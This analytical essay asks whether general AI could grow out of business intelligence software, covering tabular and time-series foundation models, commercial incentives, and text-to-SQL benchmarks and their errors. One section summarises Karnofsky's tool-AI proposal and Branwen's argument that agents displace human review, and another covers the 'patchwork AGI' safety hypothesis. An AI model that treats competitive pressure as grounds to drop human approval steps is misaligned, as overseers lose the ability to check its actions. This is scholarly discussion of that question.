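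Once the analysts have the data, they have to clean it, which takes more judgement than it seems to. Suppose the garden chain has two identical columns of temperatures from a greenhouse. If both are copies of one sensor's readings, an analyst can safely delete one. But they might come from two sensors that agreed that month because somebody had switched off the heating at one end. No program can tell which is true from the table alone, because the answer depends on facts about the greenhouse that the table doesn't contain.

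The records also lack the reasons for decisions. The program suggests 1,035 bags of charcoal and the buyer orders 900. The database stores both numbers, but not the phone call in which a shop manager told the buyer that the council was about to dig up the road. A model trained on these records would have no data to explain why the buyer departed from the recommendation.

In some companies the decisions make even less sense from outside. At one of Palantir's customers, about ten data scientists worked on a risk score, and the head of the department that received it threw it away because he didn't believe in statistics. A program trained on that company's history might infer that risk has no effect on how the company behaves, which would be true but not worth learning.

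Defenders of the route can fairly reply that AI is reducing the effort this work takes. The former Palantir employee found in 2024 that asking a chatbot to tidy a file took longer than writing a script, but language models have become much better at programming since then. More companies also keep their records in standard online software, so an engineer can reuse what they learned about one company's format at the next. Companies could save e-mails and meeting notes to fill in some of the missing reasons.

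This makes scattered records more of a delay than a barrier. But even a better program needs someone to tell it about the greenhouse and someone to give it permission to see the payroll. Developers didn't have to negotiate with anyone when they copied text from the open web, which helps explain why general models learned from text first.

### Decisions that come up once a decade

A chain of forty shops makes 20,800 weekly decisions about charcoal in ten years, but it might buy only one rival. The records therefore contain the most data on small, repetitive decisions and very little on decisions that need the broadest understanding.

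A rough calculation shows how thin the evidence is. Suppose somebody claims that a new way of choosing which companies to buy raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. An analyst would need nearly 400 purchases made the old way and nearly 400 made the new way to check this with the usual statistical confidence. At one purchase a decade, the garden chain would take more than 7,000 years to make that many.

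In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) contrasted two ways of getting a machine to do a job, and this scarcity matters for the BI route because it limits the first. Developers can train the machine directly on the job, which works when they have plenty of examples and can tell quickly whether an attempt succeeded. Or they can train it on other things until it has general skills, and rely on it to apply them to a job it has barely seen. People mostly work the second way. Humans didn't evolve to run companies, for example, but some chief executives do it well.

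Ngo argued that a machine chief executive would have to be developed in the second way, because the job combines many skills, its results take years to appear, and a machine couldn't get millions of practice runs at it. If he is right, a machine would have to become general through other training before it could run a business, which is the reverse of the order the method claim requires.

One answer to Ngo is to pool the data. A thousand similar chains could together collect 800 purchases in eight years, while a single chain would need 8,000 years. But the chains would have to show their rivals the details of their worst mistakes, and competition law limits what they may share about prices. They would also differ in ways that aren't recorded, and a recession would hit them all together. Their thousand histories would therefore contain much less information than a thousand independent trials.

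Simulation is another answer. A developer could write a model of a market and let a program run an imaginary company in it a million times. This has worked extremely well for board games, because the rules in the computer are the rules of the real game. Nobody has such rules for the garden trade, so the developer has to guess how customers and rivals will react, which is most of what the program was supposed to learn. If part of the guess is wrong, such as a rival that never cuts its prices, the program will probably learn to profit from the mistake. Simulations of office work, where the task is to fill in a form or fix a program correctly, suffer much less from this problem.

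A defender could also break the chief executive's job into smaller tasks, since some of them, such as reading reports and negotiating with suppliers, are common enough to learn from company records. But that doesn't help with deciding whether to buy the rival.

SingKoo describes the same gap in *Towards Artificial General Intelligence in Enterprise*, a business-software vendor's blog post, complaining that models built from past records fail when a new tax law or a new kind of competitor appears, because no history of it exists. SingKoo proposes a product, described as AGI, that reads documents and connects the ideas in them. The post calls the results on several companies' earnings calls "promising" but gives no measurements. The complaint is sound, and it implies that business records can't produce general intelligence without help from a system that already has it.

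### Learning from invented tables

The strongest evidence for the method claim since language models comes from foundation models for tables. Unlike Numenta's Grok, which had to learn each stream of data separately, a table model can make predictions from tables it has never seen. The best-known family is TabPFN, and developers train it roughly like this:

1. A program invents a random set of causes and effects. For example, column C might depend on columns A and B, plus some noise.
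2. It uses them to generate a table, and hides some of the entries in one column.
3. A neural network looks at the complete rows and predicts the hidden entries.
4. The training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, and the program invents another table.

According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the first TabPFN was trained on millions of artificial tables. The buyer at the garden chain could then give it a real table of past customers, whose outcomes she knows, and current customers, whose outcomes she doesn't. It would predict the missing outcomes in one step, without further training, by using the complete rows as examples.

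This approach resembles AIXI on a small, practical scale. The network was trained on a huge range of possible patterns, and in effect it weights them by how common they were in training and how well they fit the rows it is given. This training widens the range of patterns a forecasting program can use.

The method has also improved quickly. The first version could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model that can handle a million rows and 6,000 columns. It was tested on TabArena, a collection of 51 datasets that its makers selected from 1,053 to represent real-world tables, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). The model's strongest version beat the best conventional method in 96% of comparisons on TabArena. Across seven collections, this win rate ranged from 71% to 98%.

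Prior Labs sells the model and wrote the report, and on two of the collections it compared its model with published results that leave out newer rivals. But it does disclose the model's weaknesses. Carefully tuned conventional networks still did best when the table was very large, when the model had to predict for a group it had not seen, such as a new hospital or country, and when it had to predict later events from earlier ones. The size of the tables may explain some of the difficulty with later events, since TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods on tables with up to 100,000 rows. Predicting later events from earlier ones is nearly all that a business forecaster does, so it matters that the model did not beat the best methods there.

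The TabPFN-3.5 report describes a training set of synthetic tables, so the model learned to predict from companies' records without training on them. Real tables can still help. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that extra training on real datasets widened an earlier version's lead, and some rival models train mainly on real tables.

Training on synthetic data works because tables about different subjects have similar mathematical patterns, but it can't teach a network facts about the world. A network trained on random columns has no information about when people buy charcoal until it gets sales figures, and those would show that people buy it in summer but not that it burns.

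It also runs into the problem with the discount. Researchers have built similar models to estimate the effects of actions, using invented data in which they know the true effects. Given the chain's two rows, such a model could only favour whichever of the three stories had been most common in its training. That may be a reasonable guess, but the chain's records would not have helped the model choose.

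### Sales, influenza and rivers

Chronos-2, from Amazon, does for time series what TabPFN does for tables. It uses the past values of one or more related series, and anything already known about the future, such as planned promotions, to forecast the next values (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, *Chronos-2*, 2026). It gives a range of 21 levels instead of a single number, including the level that demand has a 75% chance of staying below, which the garden chain needs to set its charcoal order.

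The training set contained about 50 million real series, which the developers had expanded by mixing original ones together, and 10 million synthetic ones, each following a single quantity. All the examples in which several quantities affect one another, about 12 million groups, were synthetic. Chronos-2 therefore learned from synthetic examples how to detect the effects of promotions or the weather on sales. The developers also trained a version entirely on synthetic data because the main training set partly overlapped with the training portions of one benchmark (*Chronos-2*, 2025).

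Ansari and colleagues tested the model on a 100-task forecasting benchmark that some of them had helped to design. The model's average improvement over repeating last season's values was 5.2 percentage points higher than the strongest rival's. The model can forecast 100 time series in under a second on a mid-range graphics processor.

The tests outside business are more relevant to general intelligence. Chronos-2 roughly matched a combination of specialist forecasts of influenza-like illness and other respiratory infections in 31 European countries one week ahead, and did better further ahead. The developers also tested it on the flow of water out of 1,582 German river basins, although its training data included no records of river flow. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its median score was 0.68 with weather data and 0.15 without, so it had learned how rain turns into flow from the examples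 in its input. A group of specialist networks scored 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched them after some extra training on the rivers.

A single program that can forecast charcoal, influenza and rivers is less narrow than the one the garden chain bought. It would have greatly impressed Gorry and Scott Morton.

Ansari and colleagues also tested the model on "what if" questions by changing the planned promotions in a retail series. The sales forecast fell to the lower end of its range with no promotions and rose to the upper end with heavy ones. For a promotion that never stopped, which the shop had never tried, the model predicted high sales but with much more uncertainty. They suggest the model can act as a "simulator for strategic planning".

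A manager should be careful with that suggestion, for the same reason as with the discount. If the shop ran its promotions in weeks when it already expected plenty of customers, the model could overestimate the effect of the promotions by including sales that would have happened without them. The demonstration shows that the forecasts change sensibly with the plan. Only a trial, or good knowledge of how the shop chose its promotion weeks, could show that actual sales would change in the same way.

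### Whole databases

A company keeps its records in many linked tables. The garden chain has tables of customers, orders and products, and a customer number in the orders table points to a row in the customers table. A model that could learn from any such database would come closest to learning from business records in the form companies keep them.

Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Relational In-Context Learning via Synthetic Pre-training with Structural Prior*, explain why nobody has trained a model on a large collection of company databases. Good ones are private and scarce, and each has its own structure, so the data-integration problem affects researchers too. They generated synthetic databases instead, using public examples to learn how tables are typically arranged but inventing all the contents. They then trained a model called RDB-PFN on more than two million synthetic tasks.

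They then tested it on 19 real tasks from online shopping, clinical trials, sport and other areas, giving it between 64 and 1,024 solved examples for each. On average it did better than much larger models designed for single tables, which received the same data flattened into one table, but it did worse than those models on ordinary single tables. The model is tiny, with about 0.7 million parameters, and it can answer only yes-or-no questions.

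*Relational Transformer* (2025) took the opposite approach and trained a model on real databases from a public collection, with tasks such as predicting churn and sales. On yes-or-no tasks it had not been trained for, the model averaged 93% of the score of models trained specifically for each task. A language model more than a thousand times larger reached 84%.

These percentages make both models look better than they are, because random guessing already scores 0.5. The score is the chance that a program ranks a random customer who left above a random one who stayed. If the specially trained model scores 0.80, then 93% of that is about 0.74 and 84% is about 0.67, but guessing would already reach 62.5%. Measured from 0.5 upwards, the small model has about four-fifths of the specially trained model's advantage over guessing, and the language model has less than three-fifths. The small model's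 result is still good for a model that has never seen the task, and it shows that a small specialised model can beat a far bigger general one on business records.

Researchers in this area now treat transfer as the main thing to measure. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) sets up an open contest to train a small model as quickly as possible, and tests the model on an entire database it has never seen. This is a sensible way to test whether a model has learned about databases in general, but it doesn't test whether the model has learned about anything else.

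### Does the ability carry over beyond tables?

TabPFN-3.5 can also handle related kinds of records. Prior Labs reports that it forecasts time series better than an earlier TabPFN built for that purpose, despite having no special training on them. It also came first in a comparison of methods for linked tables, with the help of extra software to flatten databases. These gains in generality count against the view that every business prediction needs its own program.

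However, the models have become general only in subject matter. They can predict a number or category in a column about almost anything, but a person still has to choose the column, collect the examples and decide what to do with the answer. None of these results shows a table model doing other kinds of work, such as planning a project or explaining its forecast to a sceptical buyer.

Among a company's records, text is the most likely source of a wider ability. Tables often contain text, such as product names or notes on a complaint. In the tests of the openly available TabPFN-3.5, other programs first turned this text into numbers. One weighted words by how often they appear, and another used a small language model. A separate model converted pictures into numbers. The paid version reads text columns directly, by a method that Prior Labs keeps secret, but it uses them to help fill in the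 table. Chronos-2 can't read text yet, and Ansari and colleagues list this as future work.

The Relational Transformer was better than the language model at predicting which customers would leave. But the language model could attempt this task without being designed for databases, and it could also read the landlord's letter and draft a reply. The Relational Transformer only fills in the cells of a database, so it can't be tested on the letter.

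## Would commercial pressure turn narrow business software into general intelligence?

The garden chain would pay for a program that could both forecast charcoal sales and answer the landlord, and so would thousands of other companies. Competition might push vendors to keep widening their products until one product could do most cognitive tasks, which would make the product claim true. It might also push companies to link their narrow programs together, as the combination claim requires.

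### Which program has the most reason to become general?

People have suggested that several kinds of commercial software might become generally intelligent without anyone planning it, including programs that write advertisements, trade shares, or search large datasets for national security threats. Advertising and trading programs have goals that a computer can score, such as clicks or profit, so their owners can easily tell whether a change has helped.

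The trading program seems to have the most to gain from broad knowledge. To advertise a nanotechnology company, a program needs a story that people find interesting, even if it is unrealistic. To decide whether to buy the company's shares, it needs to judge whether the technology could work, and it may have to assess a cement maker or a ship insurer next. Almost any fact about the world could help a trading program make a profit, whereas the churn program has only a few columns of data about each customer.

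But an incentive to solve a problem doesn't guarantee a solution. Drug companies have had an enormous incentive to cure dementia for decades, and they still can't.

Companies may also have little incentive to take the steps towards general intelligence, even if the finished program would be profitable. Suppose a fund can spend £1 million on a faster data feed that will earn an extra £2 million a year, or £20 million over five years on a program that understands companies. The program will earn nothing until it is finished, and it may never work. The fund will probably buy the data feed, and next year it will face a similar choice. Webmind's market predictor also took a shortcut by counting words in the news without understanding them.

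### By accident or on purpose?

The main objection to an accidental origin is that anyone who knows enough to make a trading program generally intelligent by mistake also knows enough to do it on purpose. People trying to build general intelligence will usually succeed first, because they will test for general ability and keep the changes that increase it, whereas a fund has no reason to keep improving its program once it makes enough money.

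This is a good objection, but it assumes that the people trying to build general intelligence know what the fund knows, and funds keep their methods secret. It also assumes that somebody recognises that the knowledge could be used to build general intelligence. A company could profit from a technique for years before anyone realised it was enough for general intelligence, while the people pursuing that goal worked on something else.

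The large number of companies could also make an accident more likely. Suppose, with made-up figures, that five laboratories each have a 5% chance per year of building general intelligence on purpose, and 10,000 companies each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of building it by accident. The laboratories' chances add up to about 25% a year and the companies' to about 10%. The chance that the first success was an accident would then be roughly 29% (10/35).

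But adding up the companies' chances makes sense only if the companies succeed or fail independently, and many buy similar software from the same vendors. If the 10,000 companies use only 50 designs, and all users of a design succeed or fail together, the chance that the first success is an accident falls to about 0.2%.

The objection has become stronger since the early 2010s, when few people were trying to build general intelligence and many researchers thought them eccentric. Some of the best-funded companies now say that building it is their goal. One respondent to the 2011 Oxford poll expected human-level AI to come by accident from a narrow project, which was easier to believe when the deliberate projects were small.

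A BI vendor could still set out to build general intelligence. That could make the product claim true, but the vendor would have to fund research that its existing customers hadn't asked for.

### From recommending to ordering

Commercial pressure has a clearer effect on whether a program only gives advice or also acts on it. Karnofsky (2012) drew this distinction in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, while he was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example of a "tool" was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it.

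In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent can start with the same calculation of which action would maximize some measure, given the data. The tool then describes that action, its likely results and the alternatives to a person, while the agent carries the action out. A decision-support system is a tool in this sense.

Karnofsky thought a tool with general intelligence was possible and should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He argued that practically all software could already run as a tool, and that programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action. He was mainly concerned with safety, since a person can reject a tool's advice.

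Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that programs that act will outcompete programs that only advise. One reason is speed. If a person's approval takes up half of the time a trading system needs to make a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. As the program gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so the gain from removing the person grows.

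The garden chain has the same problem on a slower timescale. If it stocks 500 products in each of its forty shops, it has 20,000 orders to consider every week. At one minute each, they take about 333 hours, which is enough work for nine full-time buyers. Suppose the chain lets the program send the 98% of orders that are close to the usual quantity, and a buyer spends five minutes on each of the rest. The work falls to about 33 hours, which one buyer can do. The chain saves eight salaries even if the program's forecasts don't improve.

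People may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later the players mainly chose among moves that the programs suggested. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

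Acting can also help a program learn. If a shop sells all 30 of its bags of charcoal, its records show 30 sales even if more customers wanted a bag. A program that controls the orders can send 45 bags the next week and see whether more sell. It could also run randomised trials of discounts on its own.

Branwen also argues more generally that the best possible agent can't be worse than the best possible tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should leave things alone. The particular agent a vendor is selling may still be worse than a tool if, for example, it orders 45 bags when the shop is about to close for repairs.

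Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change. In 2012 faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent out a large number of unintended orders, losing the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. A mistaken charcoal order costs much less, and delivery by lorry gives a person time to notice it.

Karnofsky had allowed for some of this. He suggested that developers could let a program collect data with more autonomy over time, dropping particular steps of human review once they clearly worked as intended. Companies often automate other work in the same gradual way. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described first writing a program to answer a question and then, once it did so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible.

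### Why autonomy is not generality

The same administrator called self-improvement "an entirely different thing" and couldn't imagine anyone in the job wanting it. The point was to automate work the administrator already understood. The charcoal program, for example, scores the same on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence whether the buyer approves its orders or the computer sends them. It may get better at ordering charcoal once it can experiment, but it still won't be able to read the lease.

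High-frequency trading programs are among the most autonomous programs in business, and their owners strictly limit what they can do. The first chatbots built on language models could discuss almost any subject but did nothing except reply. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, laboratories are trying to make their models act more like agents because it makes business sense and users want it. These developers started with broad ability and then added autonomy.

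The pressure to automate is also weakest for the decisions that need the broadest understanding. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar distinction between fast tactical decisions and slow strategic ones in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that competition would push people to hand over decisions in which speed is critical, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. He added that people would have time to think about strategy, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. The garden chain would gain a lot by automating 20,000 small orders, but almost nothing by letting a program buy a rival without asking.

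Autonomy creates demand for generality in one way. Besides approving quantities, the nine buyers noticed when a supplier was about to go bankrupt or an invoice was in the wrong currency. Once eight of them have gone, the chain would benefit from a program that could deal with such surprises, but it has already found a cheaper solution in keeping one buyer to handle them.

### Linking programs together

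Even if no one has enough reason to make any single business program general, a group of them might be general together. Charles Simon (2023) considers this idea in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, an article for a trade site about real-time analytics. He runs FutureAI, which develops software for general intelligence.

Simon rejects the simplest version of the argument, that narrow applications will grow together once developers build enough of them. Narrow programs don't store knowledge in a general form, so other programs can't use it to become broader. He thinks narrow programs could grow together if vendors built them on a common data structure. Each component would be worth selling by itself, perhaps as better vision for a car or better understanding for a voice assistant, and the components would gradually provide a wider context for one another.

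The garden chain's data warehouse is already a common data structure of a sort. The forecasting program, the dashboard and the ordering program all use it, but none of them understands anything. Simon wants a structure that holds much more than sales records, including an internal model of the system's surroundings, a sense of time, and an imagination for comparing possible actions. Webmind's network of nodes was an attempt at something similar. Simon reports no test of his own design, and some of his criticisms of other AI are already out of date. For example, he wrote that AI could not merge information from several senses, but leading models now work with text, images and sound together.

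Drexler gives a more detailed account of how separate systems could be general, which he calls comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that an AI system performs for somebody, such as translating a document or designing a part. No service needs every ability, but people will always want new services, so the collection must include a service that develops others. Drexler wrote in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), "Automated service development is general intelligence". The development service would interpret a request, design and test a system to meet it, put the system to work, and improve it with feedback from users.

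This is a coherent way for a group of narrow systems to be general, but most of the generality comes from the service that develops new systems. A company could own a thousand narrow programs and have none that could write another. Drexler expected this ability to come from automating AI research and development, not from accumulating business products.

### A group of agents that writes a financial report

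Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, make the most direct case that general intelligence could first appear in a network. They work at Google DeepMind, and they call the idea "patchwork AGI". Their example is a financial report that no single agent in a group can produce:

1. Agent A, the coordinator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
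3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The economic argument is that the most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so companies buy cheaper ones that are good enough. This leads to many specialised agents, which companies can make money by connecting. Tomašev and colleagues think that the cost of making connections will largely determine how quickly a network grows. If the garden chain had twenty programs, connecting each pair separately would take 190 connectors, but a shared standard would take only twenty, one for each program. Such standards already exist for AI agents, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to data and software.

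They also suggest that people might recognise a patchwork AGI by whether the network routinely solves problems that none of its members could solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Solving one such problem isn't enough, since the garden chain's forecasting and ordering programs already produce an order that neither could produce alone. The network might become general gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduced a better coordinator.

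The paper presents this as a hypothesis that safety researchers should take seriously, and reports no experiment in which it happened. The larger problem for the combination claim is that the agents are already fairly general. Searching for relevant news, reading unfamiliar filings and writing code are jobs for language models, and Tomašev and colleagues mention that many of the agents could be copies of one base model. Joining such agents into a more general system is much easier than starting with a charcoal forecaster, a payroll program and a staff rota.

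### What would the links have to add?

Suppose the landlord offers the chain a new ten-year lease on one shop at a higher rent, and wants an answer within three weeks. The chain has programs for forecasts, orders, accounts, payroll and staff rotas, but it built none of them to deal with a lease. To answer the letter by linking them, the chain needs something that can do the following:

1. Read the letter and work out that the chain has to make a decision by a certain date.
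2. Divide the decision into parts, such as the shop's future sales, its costs, and the rent elsewhere.
3. Find a program for each part and translate between them, since the forecast comes in bags per week and the accounts are in pounds per month.
4. Notice that no program covers some of the parts, such as whether a planned bypass will take away passing customers, and find another way to estimate them.
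5. Recognise a bad answer, such as a ten-year forecast from a program designed to look one week ahead.
6. Weigh the results and write a reply.

A manager now does all this. A language model could do much of it, but then most of the generality would come from the model rather than from the links. The chain could test this by replacing its narrow programs with a spreadsheet. If the system could still handle leases and many other new tasks, only less accurately, the language model was the general part.

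Adding programs doesn't remove the need for a coordinator. Twenty programs can form 1,860,480 sequences of five different programs, and nearly all are useless, such as one that feeds payroll data into the charcoal forecast. The coordinator has to pick the few that make sense for a lease. Simon and Newell's heuristics were supposed to solve this problem, and each new program makes it harder.

Defenders of the combination claim sometimes point to the brain, which may have become intelligent by adding specialised parts to something like the brain of a fish. If so, general intelligence might be just a large collection of modules. But evolution selected whole animals, so it favoured parts that worked well together, and it took hundreds of millions of years. Companies choose a payroll program because it pays people correctly, whether or not it would work well as part of a mind.

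### What do buyers pay for?

Buyers mostly pay for reliability on tasks they already have, so making a product slightly more general can reduce its value to them. Suppose a vendor adds a feature that drafts replies to letters about leases and contracts. A manager, whose time costs £30 an hour, takes 30 minutes to write a reply or 10 minutes to check a draft. If she finds that the draft is wrong, she has to write the reply herself. Suppose she also fails to spot one in ten bad drafts, and each of these costs the chain £5,000.

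If the program is right 60% of the time, it saves her about nine minutes per letter on average, worth £4.60. But 4% of letters go out with a serious mistake, each costing £200 on average. With these figures, the feature doesn't pay for itself until it is right about 98% of the time. A vendor that improves it from 60% to 90% has made real progress towards a more general product, but its customers would still lose money by using it.

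Some users tolerate more mistakes. A person who wants ideas for a birthday party loses little if half of them are bad. Investors may also fund years of work before a product is reliable. A developer with such users and investors can survive the period when a broad system is often wrong, but a vendor whose customers run their stockrooms on its software would find that harder.

Several people who expect general ability to come from combined systems also describe pressures towards specialisation. Charles Simon writes that "instant gratification may slow AGI's emergence", because companies will rush each useful component to market. Yet he concludes that general intelligence has to happen because the market demands it. The market could delay general intelligence without preventing it, but demand alone doesn't guarantee supply. Tomašev and colleagues note that the software that developers add around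 a model to improve it in one field may make it worse at other tasks.

Drexler goes further and calls the practical incentives for building a single, generally intelligent agent "surprisingly weak". Customers want a translated document or a safe car journey, and don't care whether one system could provide both. He also points out that a narrow service may need broad knowledge. A translator does better if it knows some chemistry, history and psychology, although it uses them only to translate.

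The product claim is most plausible if a vendor chooses tasks that need broad knowledge, such as answering complaints. The vendor could then learn a great deal about the world while selling one well-defined service. Salesforce's stated goal of "Enterprise General Intelligence", which it distinguishes from AGI, covers work of this kind. But a vendor would still have to decide whether to develop the broad knowledge itself.

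Cost favours buying a general model over building one. If a model costs £1 billion to develop and a million companies end up using it, each company's share is £1,000. A BI vendor with 2,000 customers would have to recover £500,000 from each of them to pay for the same model. Even if those customers badly want a program that can also handle tasks such as answering a landlord, the vendor can probably provide it more cheaply by renting the ability from another company.

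## Have general AI models come out of business software, or gone into it?

The garden chain can now rent a model that reads the landlord's letter, writes database queries and explains the results. BI vendors offer this ability in their products, but it came from laboratories that trained models on text and computer code. The vendors connected those models to their software afterwards, rather than developing the ability by improving their dashboards.

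### Where the general models came from

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, trained its first GPT model in 2018 on several thousand unpublished books. It trained GPT-3 mostly on web pages, and in 2021 further trained a related model on public computer code. Neither the transformer nor these models required a company's sales records.

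Some firms that sell BI software helped pay for the work. Microsoft, the maker of Power BI, invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. But OpenAI did not build its models out of Power BI, so the investment supports at most the supply claim.

Two data-warehouse vendors, Databricks and Snowflake, came closer to the product claim. In spring 2024 each released a language model it had trained from scratch. They trained these models on text and code, as the laboratories did, and not on the records in their customers' warehouses. Both companies later made large deals to offer other developers' models, including Snowflake's $200 million deal with Anthropic in December 2025. Even companies of this size apparently found this more attractive than relying on their own models.

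The most favourable case for the BI route is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that is one of the leading developers of open models. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares and had bought about 10,000 advanced graphics processors before it set up DeepSeek in 2023. One respondent to the 2011 Oxford poll had named "the finance industry" as a possible source of human-level AI, and DeepSeek partly fits that forecast, because business prediction supplied the money and the computers. But DeepSeek's models are transformers trained on text and code, not improved trading programs, so the case doesn't support the method claim.

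### What happens to a manager's question

Companies soon connected the new models to their databases. Ma, Shankar and colleagues report in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) that a system at the transport firm Uber handles over 1.2 million queries a month. Thousands of OpenAI employees use another system to query 70,000 datasets.

Busany, Hadar and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Business Intelligence Requirements with Generative AI and Semantic Search*, follow one question through a system they built at the consulting firm Accenture. The database belongs to an imaginary bicycle shop and has 71 tables. A user asks for the total earnings per product sold in euros.

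1. The system finds the relevant tables. It takes the nouns in the question, looks for parts of the database with similar meanings, and follows the links between them. Here it needs order lines, orders, exchange rates and currencies as well as products.
2. A language model writes the query. It receives the question and a description of those tables, and replies in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The query multiplies each line of an order by an exchange rate and adds up the results for each product.
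3. The database runs the query and returns a table with two columns, the product number and the total.
4. The model explains in English what the query did.

A mistake at any of these steps can still produce a neat table. The system interpreted "earnings" in the question as sales. Busany and colleagues present this as a success, because the user didn't have to know the database's term. But many managers mean profit when they talk about earnings. If the garden chain sells 1,200 bags of charcoal at £8 and makes £3 on each, a query for sales returns £9,600 and a query for profit returns £3,600, and both run without errors.

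"Sold in euros" is ambiguous too. The query keeps only orders with a euro exchange rate, but the manager may have wanted every sale converted into euros. It also searches for the word "Euro", so if the database stores the code EUR instead, the query would return nothing, and the mistake would at least be obvious.

The explanation has its own mistake, describing the results as organised by product name when the query groups them by product number. The mistake is harmless here, but a manager who can't read SQL has only the explanation to use when checking the rest.

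A system could ask what the manager meant. *BIRD-INTERACT*, a benchmark of 600 tasks, tests this by giving models ambiguous questions and a simulated user they can ask for clarification. Another remedy is to define the company's terms in advance. *AgentOnto* (2026) describes a system that first builds a model of the business's concepts and improves it in two rounds of preparation. On two sets of questions, it answered 79.1% and 96.0% correctly, while the best of four other methods reached 46.5% and 65.7%. The system's developers ran the comparison, but the size of the gap suggests that definitions matter a good deal.

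BI analysts have long written such definitions, because they had to agree on what "earnings" meant before they could put it on a dashboard. The language model can read their definition, but it can't settle a dispute between the sales department and the accountants over which definition the company should use.

### How often are the answers right?

The best-known test of single queries is BIRD, which Li, Hui and colleagues introduced in *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* (2023). A system reads a question about one of 95 databases and writes a query, which counts as correct if it returns the same result as the official query. ChatGPT scored about 39% in early 2023. Google's Gemini-SQL2 reached 80.04% in June 2026, according to Google's own figures, reported in The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*.

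XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* uses databases from real applications, often with more than 1,000 columns. An early agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview scored under 24% on the Snow version, and by the end of May 2026 the leading system scored over 90%.

Newer benchmarks test agents, which can run several queries, write programs and read documents before they answer. Ma and colleagues' Data Agent Benchmark (DAB) spreads data over several databases, with the same customer or book number written differently in each. In *DataSpace* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent gets a folder of databases, long documents and sometimes videos, and must produce a complete table. *DSAgentBench* covers whole data-science projects, including charts and predictive models.

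| Benchmark | Task | Items | Human score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Write one query | 12,751 | 92.96% | 80.04% (Gemini-SQL2, June 2026) |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Write queries for large company databases | 547 | – | 90.31% (Native mini, May 2026) |
| DAB | Combine several databases and free text | 104 | – | 57% (GPT-5.5, 2026) |
| DataSpace | Build a table from mixed sources | 410 | – | 66.34% (Grok 4.5, August 2026) |
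| DSAgentBench | Complete a data-science project | 275 | – | 56.70% (Claude Sonnet 4.6, August 2026) |

DABstep, another test of multi-step analysis, has changed quickly. Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues drew its more than 450 questions from a financial analytics platform, and the best model in their June 2025 paper, *DABstep*, answered only 14.55% of the hard ones correctly. In March 2026 an agent from the chip maker NVIDIA took first place. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* has since stopped accepting entries for validation, and a second version of the test is coming.

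These scores are less exact than they look. Jin, Choi and colleagues had database experts check the questions and official answers for *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026). They found errors in 52.8% of a 498-question sample of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that had public official queries. One BIRD question is about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its official answer also counts kindergarten. When Jin and colleagues corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems, one rose from seventh place to first.

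The human score on BIRD is therefore hard to interpret. Careful people should often disagree with official answers that are wrong, yet the people tested matched the official answers 93% of the time. Some faulty queries still return the right result, which would partly explain the high match rate. The Spider team revised its official queries after Jin and colleagues had taken their copy, so the error rate they found may not apply to the latest scores. Even so, the 13-point gap on BIRD doesn't reliably measure the difference between machines and people.

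Scores also depend on the marking rules. DataSpace fails any table with an extra or missing column. In 60 of its failures, Grok 4.5 had worked out what it needed but then added or left out a column. If all 60 had been counted as correct, its score would have been about 81%, although the user presumably wanted some of the missing columns. DAB is more lenient. It accepts a reply that contains the right answer even if the reply also contains wrong ones, but the best agent still scored only 57%.

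The agents on DAB usually found the right data. About 90% of their wrong answers came from a bad plan or from carrying out a good plan incorrectly. One program searched patient records for "MALE" and also matched "FEMALE". No agent correctly answered any of the questions about patent records, where dates appear in many formats. *AvalancheBench* (2026) similarly finds that agents fail mainly while constructing the analysis. But choosing the data may be harder in a large company than in DAB, where the agents receive a description of a few databases. In *DSABench* (2026), an agent has to choose from 66 databases on average.

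A common way to reduce mistakes is to answer a question several times and keep the most frequent answer. If each attempt is right 70% of the time and the attempts are independent, the majority of five will be right about 84% of the time. But attempts often share a source, so they can all repeat its errors. In *A Design Space for Data Agents*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the ten best systems in a competition they had organised. The runner-up tried to collect four matching answers to each question, but reused the same extracted tables for every attempt. The winner's records show two cases in which five rounds of voting produced no votes for a table that the reference solution used.

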